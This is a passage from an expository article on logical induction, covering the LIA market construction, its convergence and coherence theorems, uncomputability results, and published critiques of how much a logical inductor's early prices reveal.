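1. It runs the deductive process to obtain the published list D_n.
2. It runs the first n programs on the trader list, within their time limits, to obtain their formulas.
3. It applies Budgeter to each trader for each relevant budget, using D_n and the past prices.
4. It adds the results with their weights to obtain the firm's order as a formula in today's prices.
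5. It searches for prices at which this order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, and publishes the first ones it finds.

The proof that this works is short once the subroutines are in place. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the prices. It appears on the list as, say, trader k. The firm ignores its orders from before day k, but those can change its net worth by only a fixed amount, so the late starter exploits the prices too. For some budget b, so does the copy with that budget. This copy makes up a fixed share 2^(−k−b) of the firm, and all the other copies together lose at most $2. In every plausible world, therefore,

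firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × copy's net worth − 2.

If an efficient trader exploited the prices, its copy's net worth would have no upper limit, and neither would the firm's. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm's total gain stays below $1 in every world, so no efficient trader can exploit them. The same inequality limits the copy's winnings to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, and estimates of how many errors LIA can make start from this limit.

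The late start and the weights can make a trader's influence tiny, but the proof only requires its share to be above zero, because an unlimited gain multiplied by any fixed positive number is still unlimited.

### A toy market

A market with one sentence and two traders is small enough to work out by hand. On day 10, let trader 1 demand 0.9 − p shares of φ at price p, and let trader 2 demand 0.3 − p. Trader 1 buys below 90 cents and sells above, so it acts as if φ had a probability of 90%, and trader 2 acts as if it had a probability of 30%. The other eight traders on the list are inactive. If no copy has run out of money, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and the firm's demand is

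1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p.

This is zero at p = 0.7. At that price trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4, and after weighting, each order comes to 0.1 shares. The price is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, with trader 1's 0.9 counted twice.

On day 10 the permitted gain is about 0.1 cents, so MarketMaker accepts any price from about 0.696 to about 0.702 and may not stop at exactly 0.7. If the same two traders had traded on day 2, when the permitted gain is 25 cents, it would have accepted any price from 0.26 to 1 and published the first one it tried in that range.

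Now suppose trader 1 has made bad bets on other sentences and runs out of money. If each trader had a single budget, trader 1 would vanish at once, leaving only the demand 0.3 − p, and the price would fall to 0.3. In the actual construction, it has infinitely many copies, and its possible losses stop them one by one, starting with the smallest budget. If trader 2 keeps all its copies, the price moves as follows:

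| Copies of trader 1 still trading | Trader 1's weight | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1/2 | 0.70 |
| budgets of $2 or more | 1/4 | 0.60 |
| budgets of $3 or more | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| budgets of $4 or more | 1/16 | 0.42 |
| budgets of $5 or more | 1/32 | 0.37 |

With further losses, the price approaches 0.3. It changes because a trader that bets on φ has lost money on other sentences, not because new information about φ has arrived.

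### How a published theorem changes the price

With all copies of both traders active, the price was 0.7. If the deductive process now publishes φ, the price stays there until some trader acts, because MarketMaker does not read the published list. Suppose trader 3, which has weight 1/8, is a program that buys one share of φ every day from the day of publication on, at any price. The firm's demand becomes 0.65 − 0.75p, and the price rises to about 0.87.

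At that price, trader 2 sells about 0.57 shares a day. Since φ is now true in every plausible world, it loses 13 cents on each share. If it starts with a clean record, it has lost a dollar after 14 days, and its smallest copy stops. Trader 2's weight drops to 1/8 and the price rises to 0.98. It now loses only about 1.4 cents a day, so it takes another 70 days to lose the second dollar. The next copy then stops, and the remaining traders together would still buy on balance at a price of 1, so MarketMaker can set the price there. At that price, nobody can profit from φ any more. Trader 2's surviving copies go on selling φ forever, but they lose nothing, so Budgeter never removes them.

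LIA thus has no separate step for recording a theorem. Publication changes which worlds are plausible, some traders run out of money, and the price moves. If trader 3 had come much later on the list, it would have had less weight, and trader 2 would have needed to lose more before the price reached 1. In a market with thousands of sentences and traders, it would be hard to trace why a price moved. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and they allow that a more principled account of individual updates may be possible.

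### Forerunners

Choosing a forecast by calculating how a gambler would respond to it is an older idea than LIA. In defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Glenn Shafer and others developed in the 2000s, a forecaster announces a probability for an event such as rain, knowing the formula a gambler will use to bet against it. If the formula is continuous, she can always find a probability at which the gambler gains nothing, by the same argument as for the trader with one sentence. The gambler can represent a statistical test that the forecasts should pass, and a mixture of gamblers can represent many tests at once.

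Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of the market to Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used similar mechanisms to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. They describe their own result as extending this idea to bets on all the sentences of a formal language. These bets can also concern the market's own prices, and some may never be settled.

### What a step costs

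Every step of LIA is a finite computation, but some steps are enormous. If the firm's order covers 20 sentences, checking one list of prices means computing the gain for 2^20 (about a million) combinations of true and false. Even if MarketMaker tried only whole-cent prices, it would have about 10^40 lists to check, and late in the process it needs finer prices. The number of traders grows by one a day, and each can trade in more sentences as its time limit increases. Budgeter also has to check combinations of truth values to find the plausible worlds, and it does this for every copy.

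Garrabrant and his co-authors call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" but give no formula for the total. They designed the definitions to make the proofs clear, and the running time depends on choices they leave open, such as the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They expect a trade-off between how long a day's prices take to compute and how many days the prices take to settle, and leave it to others to quantify.

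Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence by its simplicity. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, but practical ensemble methods similarly consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalize complexity. The researchers hope that logical induction will also lead to practical methods. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a fixed collection of very fast traders, and replacing the exhaustive search with a standard approximation such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. The toy market above is of this kind, since a short program could compute its prices directly from the traders' formulas. A program with a fixed collection of traders would lose the guarantee, because the proof relies on eventually including every efficient trader. They considered whether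 it would still learn to respect logical patterns an empirical question, which had not been tested when they wrote.

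## What the probabilities converge to

Much of what Garrabrant and colleagues prove about logical inductors concerns the prices after unlimited time, although even a single day's prices can take far too long to compute. They show that the price of each sentence approaches a limit and that these limits together obey all the laws of probability. Their proofs use only the criterion, so the results hold for every logical inductor, not just LIA. In each proof, they suppose that the prices go wrong in some way and describe an efficient trader that would then exploit them. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that the deductive process publishes the theorems of PA and that PA is free of contradictions.

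### Every price settles down

For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a single number as n grows. This number is the limit probability of φ, written P_∞(φ).

If the price of φ never converged, a trader could exploit the market. The price would have to keep crossing some gap, for example by falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents infinitely often. The trader could buy one share below 40 cents, sell it above 60 cents and repeat. It would gain at least 20 cents each round and never risk more than 40 cents of its own money, so its total gains would have no limit. It would make these gains without learning whether φ is true, so the argument also covers sentences that the deductive process never proves or disproves.

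The full proof has to deal with two details. The trader must vary its orders continuously, and it must not buy too much. A trader that bought 10 shares over several cheap days and sold them, then did the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, would make money on every batch. But its possible losses would grow with the batches, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues construct therefore keeps its holding H between 0 and 1 share. With the prices above, it does the following:

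- At 40 cents or less, it buys the missing 1 − H shares.
- Between 40 and 45 cents, it buys a fraction of the missing amount, which shrinks to nothing at 45 cents.
- Between 45 and 55 cents, it does nothing.
- Above 55 cents, it sells a growing fraction of its holding, and from 60 cents it sells everything.

Everything it buys costs at least 5 cents per share less than 50 cents, and everything it sells brings in at least 5 cents per share more. After any number of days, therefore,

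cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (total shares bought and sold so far).

The trader's holding reaches both 0 and 1 infinitely often, so the total on the right has no upper limit. The shares it owns can't have negative value, so its net worth grows without limit in every world.

The theorem rules out endless swings but permits any finite number of them, so a price can stay at 90 cents for a million days and then fall to 10.

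### The laws of probability hold in the limit

The limit probabilities are coherent, meaning that they meet the three requirements from the first section, on theorems, refutable sentences and pairs of sentences that exclude each other. The third can fail in two ways, so the proof needs four traders.

| Error in the limit prices | What the trader does every day |
|---|---|
| PA proves φ, but φ costs less than 1 | buys φ |
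| PA refutes φ, but φ costs more than 0 | sells φ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, but "φ or ψ" costs less than the two together | buys "φ or ψ", sells φ and ψ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, but "φ or ψ" costs more than the two together | sells "φ or ψ", buys φ and ψ |

Suppose that φ costs 30 cents, ψ costs 40 cents and "φ or ψ" costs 60 cents. The third trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents. If φ or ψ turns out to be true, the trader collects a dollar on "φ or ψ" and owes a dollar on the true one. If neither is true, it collects and owes nothing. Either way it keeps 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade the next day.

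The trade is safe only once the published theorems have ruled out the worlds in which φ and ψ are both true, because in those worlds the trader would owe two dollars and collect one. The prices must also stay near their limits, or the 10 cents could turn into a loss. Both conditions hold from some day on, the second because every price converges. The trader is hard-coded not to trade before that day.

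The price of a theorem converges to 1, and the price of a refutable sentence converges to 0. The price of each claim about a digit of π therefore converges to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For undecidable sentences, coherence only constrains how the limits relate to one another. For example, the limits for "PA is consistent" and its negation must add up to 1. The stronger claim that PA stays consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom implies that PA is consistent, so its limit can be no higher than the limit for "PA is consistent". By Gaifman's theorem, a sentence's limiting probability under P_∞ is the probability that it is true in a randomly drawn model of PA.

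Other methods also become coherent in the limit, including an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues point this out, and they see the main advantage of logical induction in how its prices behave before the limit. Pricing every sentence at 0 until its proof appears is not coherent even in the limit, because both "PA is consistent" and its negation stay at 0.

### Undecidable sentences stay between 0 and 1

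The limit P_∞(φ) is greater than 0 unless PA refutes φ, and less than 1 unless PA proves φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

Suppose PA does not refute φ but the price of φ approaches 0. A trader can set aside a dollar and buy one share once the price is below 1/2, another once it is below 1/4, another once it is below 1/8, and so on. Its purchases cost at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, never more than a dollar, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. Since PA never refutes φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and in such worlds the trader's net worth has no upper limit. So the price cannot approach 0. By the same reasoning, with a trader that sells φ at higher and higher prices, the price of an unprovable sentence cannot approach 1.

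The price can still be 0 or 1 on particular days. LIA prices every sentence outside that day's order at 0, including many that PA will never refute. Cromwell's rule, a stricter maxim named by Dennis Lindley, is that statisticians should never give probability 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. Logical inductors do not satisfy the natural extension of this rule to unproved sentences. Non-dogmatism guarantees only that their prices do not converge to 0 or 1 without a proof or a refutation.

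The distance from the extremes depends on how hard the sentence is to specify. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed computer. Then there is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

- if PA does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ));
- if PA does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Each extra bit halves the guaranteed minimum, so a sentence that needs 20 more bits than another has a minimum about a million times smaller. As in Occam's razor, simpler hypotheses get more initial credence. One can derive these bounds by letting a single trader bet on all sentences, with smaller budgets for sentences whose shortest programs are longer. The bounds do not fix P_∞(φ), because C can be tiny. For "PA is consistent", they exclude 0 and 1 but allow the price to converge to a value near 5% or near 95%.

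Some theories have infinitely many axioms, so it is not enough to treat them one sentence at a time. One such theory is the usual foundation of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). Suppose the deductive process publishes only truths of pure logic, in a language with a membership symbol but no axioms about it. If the limit gave each axiom of ZFC an independent chance of 50%, the chance that the first n all hold would be 2^(−n), and the chance that all of them hold would be 0. A stronger theorem rules this out. For any list of sentences that a program can generate and that are jointly consistent with the published theory, the limit probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number for every n. If ZFC is consistent, its axioms therefore have a positive limit probability of all being true.

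### Comparison with Solomonoff's ideal predictor

This theorem also implies that the limit is a good predictor of sequences that have nothing to do with mathematics. The standard of comparison is the universal semimeasure M, which underlies Solomonoff's theory of prediction. M(01101) is the probability that the output of a computer that can run any program begins with 01101, if each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss. If a k-bit program prints a sequence, every beginning of that sequence has probability at least 2^(−k), however long that beginning is. M therefore gives some weight to every computable pattern, and more to simple ones. It is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 011010 and 011011 may add up to less than the probability of 01101.

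To compare the two, add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the formal language, with no axioms about them. They could stand for future observations. P_∞(01101) is then the limit probability of the sentence "b_2, b_3 and b_5 are true, and b_1 and b_4 are false". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that some positive constant C satisfies

P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ)

for every finite string of bits σ. A common way to score a predictor charges it log₂(1/q) points if it gave probability q to the string that occurred, so a lower score is better. By this measure, P_∞ never falls behind M by more than log₂(1/C) points, no matter how long the string. If C were 1/1,000, the total shortfall over an infinite sequence would be at most about 10 points.

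M does not dominate P_∞ in return. If the bits stand for the truth values of all the sentences of arithmetic, in some fixed order, a program can list the conditions under which the sequence describes a complete and consistent extension of PA: the bit for each axiom is 1, the bits for φ and "not φ" differ, and so on. By the theorem about infinite lists of sentences, P_∞ gives a positive probability to all these conditions holding together. M gives this probability 0, because otherwise a computer fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such an extension, and no computer has such a chance.

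The difference comes from how a program can approach each one. A program can approach M from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that print the string, so its estimate never falls. A logical inductor's prices can rise or fall, and no program can approach P_∞ through rising estimates alone. P_∞ can therefore give weight to sequences that M cannot capture. But no program can compute either M or P_∞ exactly, so the comparison does not show how well a logical inductor predicts on any given day.

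### Why no program can compute the limit

A program can calculate the price of φ on any given day, but no program can calculate P_∞(φ) to any desired accuracy for every φ. Every coherent assignment for PA is uncomputable in this sense.

Suppose a program could calculate a coherent P(φ) to within 1/4 for every sentence φ. We could then build a second program, a sorter, that outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. A theorem of PA has probability 1, so its estimate is at least 3/4 and the sorter outputs "yes". A refutable sentence has probability 0, so its estimate is at most 1/4 and the sorter outputs "no". The sorter would therefore separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, though it could output either answer for undecidable ones.

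Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences supplies a sentence δ that PA proves equivalent to "the sorter answers 'no' to δ". There are two cases:

- The sorter answers "no". Its run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove that it gives this answer. PA then proves δ, and the sorter should have answered "yes".
- The sorter answers "yes". PA can prove this too, so it refutes δ, and the sorter should have answered "no".

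Both cases are impossible, so there is no such sorter and no program that computes a coherent assignment.

Each day's prices are computable, so by the same argument they are never coherent. On every day, some theorem costs 50 cents or less or some refutable sentence costs more than 50 cents. The market eventually corrects each of these errors, but others always remain. No program can calculate how long to wait for a price to come within a given distance of its limit, because such a program would make the limit computable.

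Philosophers who study scientific inference have met the same obstacle. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from Hilary Putnam's two conditions on a logic of induction: its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner, ideally by computation. Any such language will include arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues find that if the probabilities have to respect what is provable in arithmetic, a formula of arithmetic can define them but no program can compute them. The limit of a logical inductor is also definable but not computable. Because the daily prices are computable, a formula can define their limits by referring to what the prices do from some day on. Logical induction meets Putnam's second condition only in part, by offering a computable sequence of approximations.

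### Universal claims and their instances

Many conjectures, such as Goldbach's, state that every whole number has some property that a computer can check. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as a reasoner sees more and more instances of such a claim confirmed, it should approach certainty that the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement Gaifman inductivity, and their logical inductors do not meet it.

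For example, the consistency of PA amounts to the claim that, for every n, no PA proof of at most n characters ends in 0=1. For each n, a computer can check all the strings up to that length, so PA proves the instance and its probability approaches 1. But PA does not prove the universal claim, so by non-dogmatism the probability of that claim approaches a number below 1, however many instances are checked.

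Viewed as a distribution over models of PA, P_∞ gives positive probability to models that contain extra elements besides the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A universal claim can hold for all the ordinary numbers and fail for one of the extra elements. A reasoner who learns only the theorems of PA cannot rule these models out, because all those theorems are true in them. Mathematicians who are nearly certain that PA is consistent are relying on more than its theorems. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom would make its probability approach 1, but the same problem would arise for the consistency of the enlarged theory.

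It might seem better to make an exception to non-dogmatism for universal claims whose instances have all been confirmed. But a method that did so consistently would run into a theorem of Alfred Tarski, by which no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The conflict is easiest to see if the demand covers all universal claims, including those whose instances contain further quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". Suppose that a coherent P meets this demand:

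1. PA proves every true statement about a particular finite calculation, so P gives it probability 1.
2. If all the instances of a universal claim have probability 1, then so does the claim.
3. If "there is an x such that…" is true, then some instance of it is true and implies it, so it has probability 1 whenever its true instances do.
4. Repeating the last two steps for each further quantifier gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0.

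If the computable prices converged to $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 for every false one, a sentence φ would be true exactly when its price eventually stayed above 50 cents. Because the prices are computable, that condition can be written as a formula of arithmetic. This contradicts Tarski's theorem, which states that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth.

Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to prove a similar result about Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework. In that framework, the number symbols always refer to the ordinary numbers and every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them or approach them in the limit. Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and required only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable, since these determine all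 the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language. They also argue that dropping Gaifman's condition alone does not help, because the condition follows from the assumption that every model contains only the ordinary numbers.

Garrabrant and colleagues state Gaifman's demand only for simple universal claims, but they report that even this version cannot be combined with a computable approximation and coherence in the limit. They also report that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable sequence of probabilities approaches an assignment that is non-dogmatic, meets Gaifman's demand and is coherent in even a very weak sense. Any method therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. The 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues gives up computability to keep Gaifman's demand. Logical induction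 keeps computability, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism, but gives up certainty about universal claims.

### The limit does not satisfy the criterion

A logical inductor's prices approach P_∞, but an efficient trader could exploit someone who charged the P_∞ prices from the first day and never changed them. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher writing under the name Diffractor, shows that this is true of any price list that never changes. If the list is incoherent, a trader can profit from its inconsistencies, so the interesting case is a coherent list.

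The symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on provide the tree of sentences the trader needs. Level m of the tree has one sentence for each string of m bits, stating that the first m symbols have those truth values. Exactly one of these 2^m sentences is true. The trader goes through the tree level by level. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends one dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never change, every sale returns exactly what the trader paid, so it can never be more than a dollar down.

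The trader's possible gains have no limit. The prices at level m add up to 1, so at least one of the 2^m sentences costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. By day 2,046 the trader has tried every string of up to 10 bits, so on at least one day its dollar bought 1,024 shares or more. If the sentence it bought then is true, the trader was at least $1,023 ahead on that day. The theory never refutes any of these sentences, so all these outcomes stay plausible. Gains can be unlimited even in a single world. If we follow the cheaper branch at every level, the price at least halves each time, and in the world this path describes, the trader's net worth reaches higher and higher peaks.

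When prices change, the trader can no longer count on selling a share for what it paid, so its small losses can add up without limit. Diffractor concludes that the criterion restricts how prices approach their limits as well as the limits themselves, and suspects that the criterion is too strong. The post distinguishes two kinds of protection within the criterion. P_∞ is protected against traders that profit in every plausible world, because it is coherent, but not against traders that buy underpriced sentences and become rich in some plausible world.

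Diffractor suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. The first would count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The world in which the tree trader becomes rich has no finite description, because if a program could generate its bits, their combined price would stay above some positive number. It may be unreasonable to demand protection in a world that nobody could specify. The second would require the trader's net worth to grow toward infinity and stay high. The tree trader doesn't meet this requirement, because even in its best world it is a dollar down on most days.

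According to a reply under the post, the second change would not help. A trader could look for sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … such that a share in the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on each conjunction. It would spend at most a dollar in total and own at least one share in every conjunction. If all the sentences were true, its net worth would grow without limit and stay high. The reply only sketches how to make this strategy continuous.

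Demski finds the result puzzling but "far from damning". It is puzzling partly because a reasoner's opinions are supposed to improve toward some final state of knowledge, and he notes that logical inductors do come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones. He also describes unpublished work, in which Sam Eisenstat did most of the proof, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. The two criteria differ for a single deductive process, but the aim is a method that works for any deductive process, as LIA does. Demski recalls a theorem that any such method satisfying the weaker criterion also satisfies the original one.

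If that is right, the weaker criterion admits additional methods only if they are tailored to a particular deductive process. The fixed list P_∞ is tailored in this way because from the first day it contains the truth about every theorem the process will publish. A reasoner who does not know whether the process will publish b_1 or its negation cannot choose one fixed probability that is right in both cases. Demski thinks the 2016 paper should have defined its criterion for all deductive processes at once. His defence depends on a theorem he stated from memory, possibly omitting some technical assumptions, and when a reader later asked for the details, he had not yet written them up.

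## The objection that early outputs carry no information

The convergence theorems describe prices after unlimited time, but anyone who ran a logical inductor would see only finitely many days of prices. Critics object that the criterion does not constrain those prices at all. Taken literally, the objection is correct and follows from a theorem in the 2016 paper.

### Replacing the prices on finitely many days

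Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days and one of them is a logical inductor, so is the other. They give the example of a logical inductor whose prices on the 23rd day are all set to 0. The result is still a logical inductor.

If we replace LIA's prices up to day 1,000 with a list that prices "1+1=2" at 0 and "1+1=3" at 1, the altered market still satisfies the criterion. So if we know only that a program is a logical inductor, we can infer nothing about its output on day 1,000.

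To see why, suppose an efficient trader exploited the altered market. We could then build a second trader that exploits the original market. It places no orders until day 1,001, then copies the first trader's orders. Those orders may depend on the altered early prices, which the second trader cannot observe in the original market. But if only finitely many of those prices differ from 0, they fit into a finite table that we can build into the second trader. From day 1,001 on, both traders buy and sell the same amounts at the same prices. Their net worths differ only by what the first trader gained or lost in its first 1,000 days, which is bounded. So the second trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

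Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a program is a logical inductor by watching its output, even for a billion days. The criterion still constrains the program's long-run behavior. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a reasoner who assigns the limit probabilities every day fails the criterion, even though she gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. A reasoner can satisfy it after assigning nonsensical probabilities for a billion days, provided she then switches to LIA's.

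Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor may occasionally reach an unwarranted conclusion, such as complete certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. They add that it always corrects such errors. The logical induction criterion does not limit how long a correction can take.

### LIA's own early prices

LIA is a specific algorithm, so its prices on day 1,000 are no longer arbitrary once a programmer has fixed all its details. A defender could reply that the theorem about replaced prices is about the criterion, and that nobody would deliberately run a version of LIA with spoiled prices.

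LIA's early prices are uninformative for most sentences. Each day it computes prices only for the sentences in the trading firm's order and assigns 0 to all the others. Suppose a user asks on day 1,000 about "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and no active trader has placed an order on any sentence about that digit. LIA assigns 0 to this sentence and to the corresponding sentences for the other nine digits, although one of the ten must be true. A price of 0 can mean that the deductive process has refuted a sentence or that no trader has placed an order on it, and the user cannot tell which from the price alone. She could check the firm's order and disregard the price of any sentence missing from it, but she would still have no answer to her question.

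The order in which traders join the firm also affects early prices, and the proof that LIA works does not specify that order. A programmer could put a million copies of a trader that never trades at the front of the list. The firm would then make no trades for the first million days, and LIA would price every sentence at 0, including "1+1=2". Every theorem about LIA would still hold for this version. Even without these added copies, the list probably begins with many idle traders, because most short programs do not produce a valid trading strategy.

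### Learning in a timely manner

At finite times, a logical inductor can price sentences accurately before their proofs appear. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Let φ_n be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. PA can prove each φ_n by tracing the program's full run, but the deductive process might not publish the proof until day 10^n. A fast program can write out φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on without running the slow one.

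Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of φ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs of these statements take. If the price fell below, say, 0.99 infinitely often, a patient trader like the one described earlier could exploit the market. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

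The paper calls this learning in a timely manner. A market gives the sentences φ_n the probabilities p_n in a timely manner if, for every margin ε, there is a day N such that on every later day n

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε.

The definition puts no limit on N, so learning can begin arbitrarily late. "Timely" means only that, once learning has begun, the price of φ_n is right by day n. A market whose prices did not reflect the pattern for the first 10^100 days would qualify if it priced the sentences correctly from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how well their algorithm meets a requirement it satisfies only asymptotically.

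### Pointwise and uniform convergence

In 2017 Tarn Fletcher linked to a Tumblr essay in an online forum post titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. The essay's author, who goes by Rob, restated his case in the discussion. He did not dispute any of the theorems. His central claim was that the criterion is too weak and that its definition of exploitation ignores speed. The definition determines whether a trader can make an unlimited profit from a flaw in the prices, but not how soon the market corrects the flaw.

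Rob explained the consequence with a standard distinction from mathematical analysis. We can number the patterns that a logical inductor should learn 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fix a margin of error.

- Convergence is pointwise if, for each pattern k, there is a day N_k after which the prices fit pattern k to within the margin.
- Convergence is uniform if there is a single day N after which the prices fit every pattern to within the margin.

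Suppose a market fits pattern k from day 100^k on. Convergence is then pointwise, because the market eventually fits each pattern. On day one million it fits only the first three, and on any later day there are still infinitely many that it does not yet fit. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee only pointwise convergence, and they do not specify the day N_k by which the market has learned pattern k. The market has learned any finite set of patterns by the latest of their N_k, but the theorems do not specify that day either.

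On day n, at most n traders have joined the trading firm, and infinitely many have not. Someone who picks a trader and a day, knowing only that the market eventually resists every efficient trader, cannot rule out that the firm will admit that trader after that day. Rob concluded that we cannot infer from the criterion whether the market resists any particular trader today.

Fletcher found this the most interesting part of the essay and pointed to its example, a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning. Suppose that for every n, the market will raise the price of φ_n to at least 10% at some time after day n. Then, by the theorem, the price of φ_n is already close to 10% or higher on day n, once n is large enough. How large n must be depends on the sequence of sentences, so for an infinite set of sequences there may be no day by which the theorem applies to all of them.

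### Finding a root by listing the rationals

Rob compared two ways of finding a root of a function, a number at which the function equals 0. For example, the positive root of x² − 2 is √2. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess using the slope of the curve. If it starts from 1, its next guesses are 1.5, about 1.4167 and about 1.414216, and after four steps the error is less than two trillionths.

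The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries one at each step. It also succeeds in the limit, because it eventually reaches fractions as close to √2 as required. But the first trillion entries might all be larger than 1,000, so although both methods converge, only Newton's is useful. Rob thinks that the second method, like constructions that list all the traders, meets the technical requirement of convergence but defeats its purpose.

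Rob made the point about LIA with the number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. Suppose someone alters LIA so that it admits no traders beyond number 3↑↑↑3. The altered algorithm no longer has to resist every efficient trader, so it loses all the guarantees that rest on the criterion. But trader k cannot affect any price before day k, so the two versions publish identical prices on every day that a user could live to see. Rob argued that if those prices are good, the reason must lie in how the firm combines the early traders, because the rest of the infinite list contributes nothing to those prices.

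Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a related paper on forecasting, replied that the altered algorithm would still resist every trader on its shortened list. Rob answered that the paper's theorems depend on resistance to all efficient traders, and that only finitely many of their infinitely many results would remain. Kosoy did not think this damage was disproportionate. To learn a given sequence of theorems to within a given margin, the market has to resist only one suitable trader, so the result survives if that trader is on the shortened list.

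Users care about a limited number of patterns, so Kosoy's point matters more to them than Rob's count. They need to know whether the traders that detect those patterns come early on the list. The criterion doesn't determine this, and Kosoy and Rob also argued about the order of the traders.

### The order of the traders

Rob's essay likened LIA to a robot author that generates every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. Kosoy objected that the order need not be arbitrary. Simple strategies are more likely to be useful than complicated ones, by Occam's razor. A programmer can therefore give a trader whose program is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), just as Solomonoff's theory weights hypotheses.

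Rob contrasted LIA with structural risk minimization, a statistical method for choosing how complicated a model should be. Someone fitting a curve to data may not know whether to use a straight line, a parabola or a polynomial of higher degree. A more flexible curve always fits the data at least as well, but it may be fitting noise. The method considers increasingly flexible classes of curves and accepts a more flexible one only if the better fit outweighs the added risk of fitting noise. Like LIA, it draws on an infinite list, and it would eventually reach the best class in any order. With limited data, though, its success depends on taking the classes in order of flexibility. Rob saw no comparable order in LIA.

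Kosoy thought structural risk minimization and LIA were alike. Structural risk minimization accepts any list of hypotheses, and it can be very slow when the best one comes late in the list. It works for polynomials because most real-world functions are fairly smooth, so a low degree usually gives a good approximation. She thought that the order expresses prior knowledge about the world in both cases, and that a user of LIA can supply such knowledge too.

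Rob accepted that one could order the traders by complexity, though perhaps not computably, and said he would be interested in the results. He thought results about a particular good order would show whether methods like LIA work in practice, while results that hold for every order must also hold for orders that put nonsense traders first. Kosoy replied that a program can order traders by complexity as long as each one has a time limit. She did not know whether two programming languages, which assign different lengths to the same strategy, would lead to similar logical inductors.

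### No program can compute the waiting time

Alex Mennen argued in the same discussion that no general method can tell users how long they will have to wait. If they knew, patient users might accept a long wait.

No program can compute, for every sentence φ, a day w(φ) from which the price of φ stays within 1/4 of its limit. If one could, the price on day w(φ) would estimate the limit closely enough for the sorter described earlier to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The self-referential sentence δ showed that no program can separate them.

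The argument extends to any schedule that a program can compute, however long the waits. A user could wait 10^L days before trusting the price of a sentence with L symbols, or replace 10^L with a tower of L tens. Looking up a price on its scheduled day is still a computation, and no computation can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. So some theorem must be priced at 50 cents or less on its scheduled day, or some refutable sentence must be priced above 50 cents. There must be infinitely many such failures, because a program could correct any finite number of them from a table and would then separate the two.

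Mennen granted that the paper offers subtler senses in which prices can be good before they approach their limits. But those theorems also say only that a pattern will hold eventually, and he thought that was no more informative than the original guarantee. Sequences that repeat one sentence forever support him, because learning such a sequence in a timely manner just means that the sentence's price approaches its limit. No program can name a starting day for every sequence and be right whenever the sentences are all theorems or all refutable, because it would then also give waiting times for single sentences, which is impossible.

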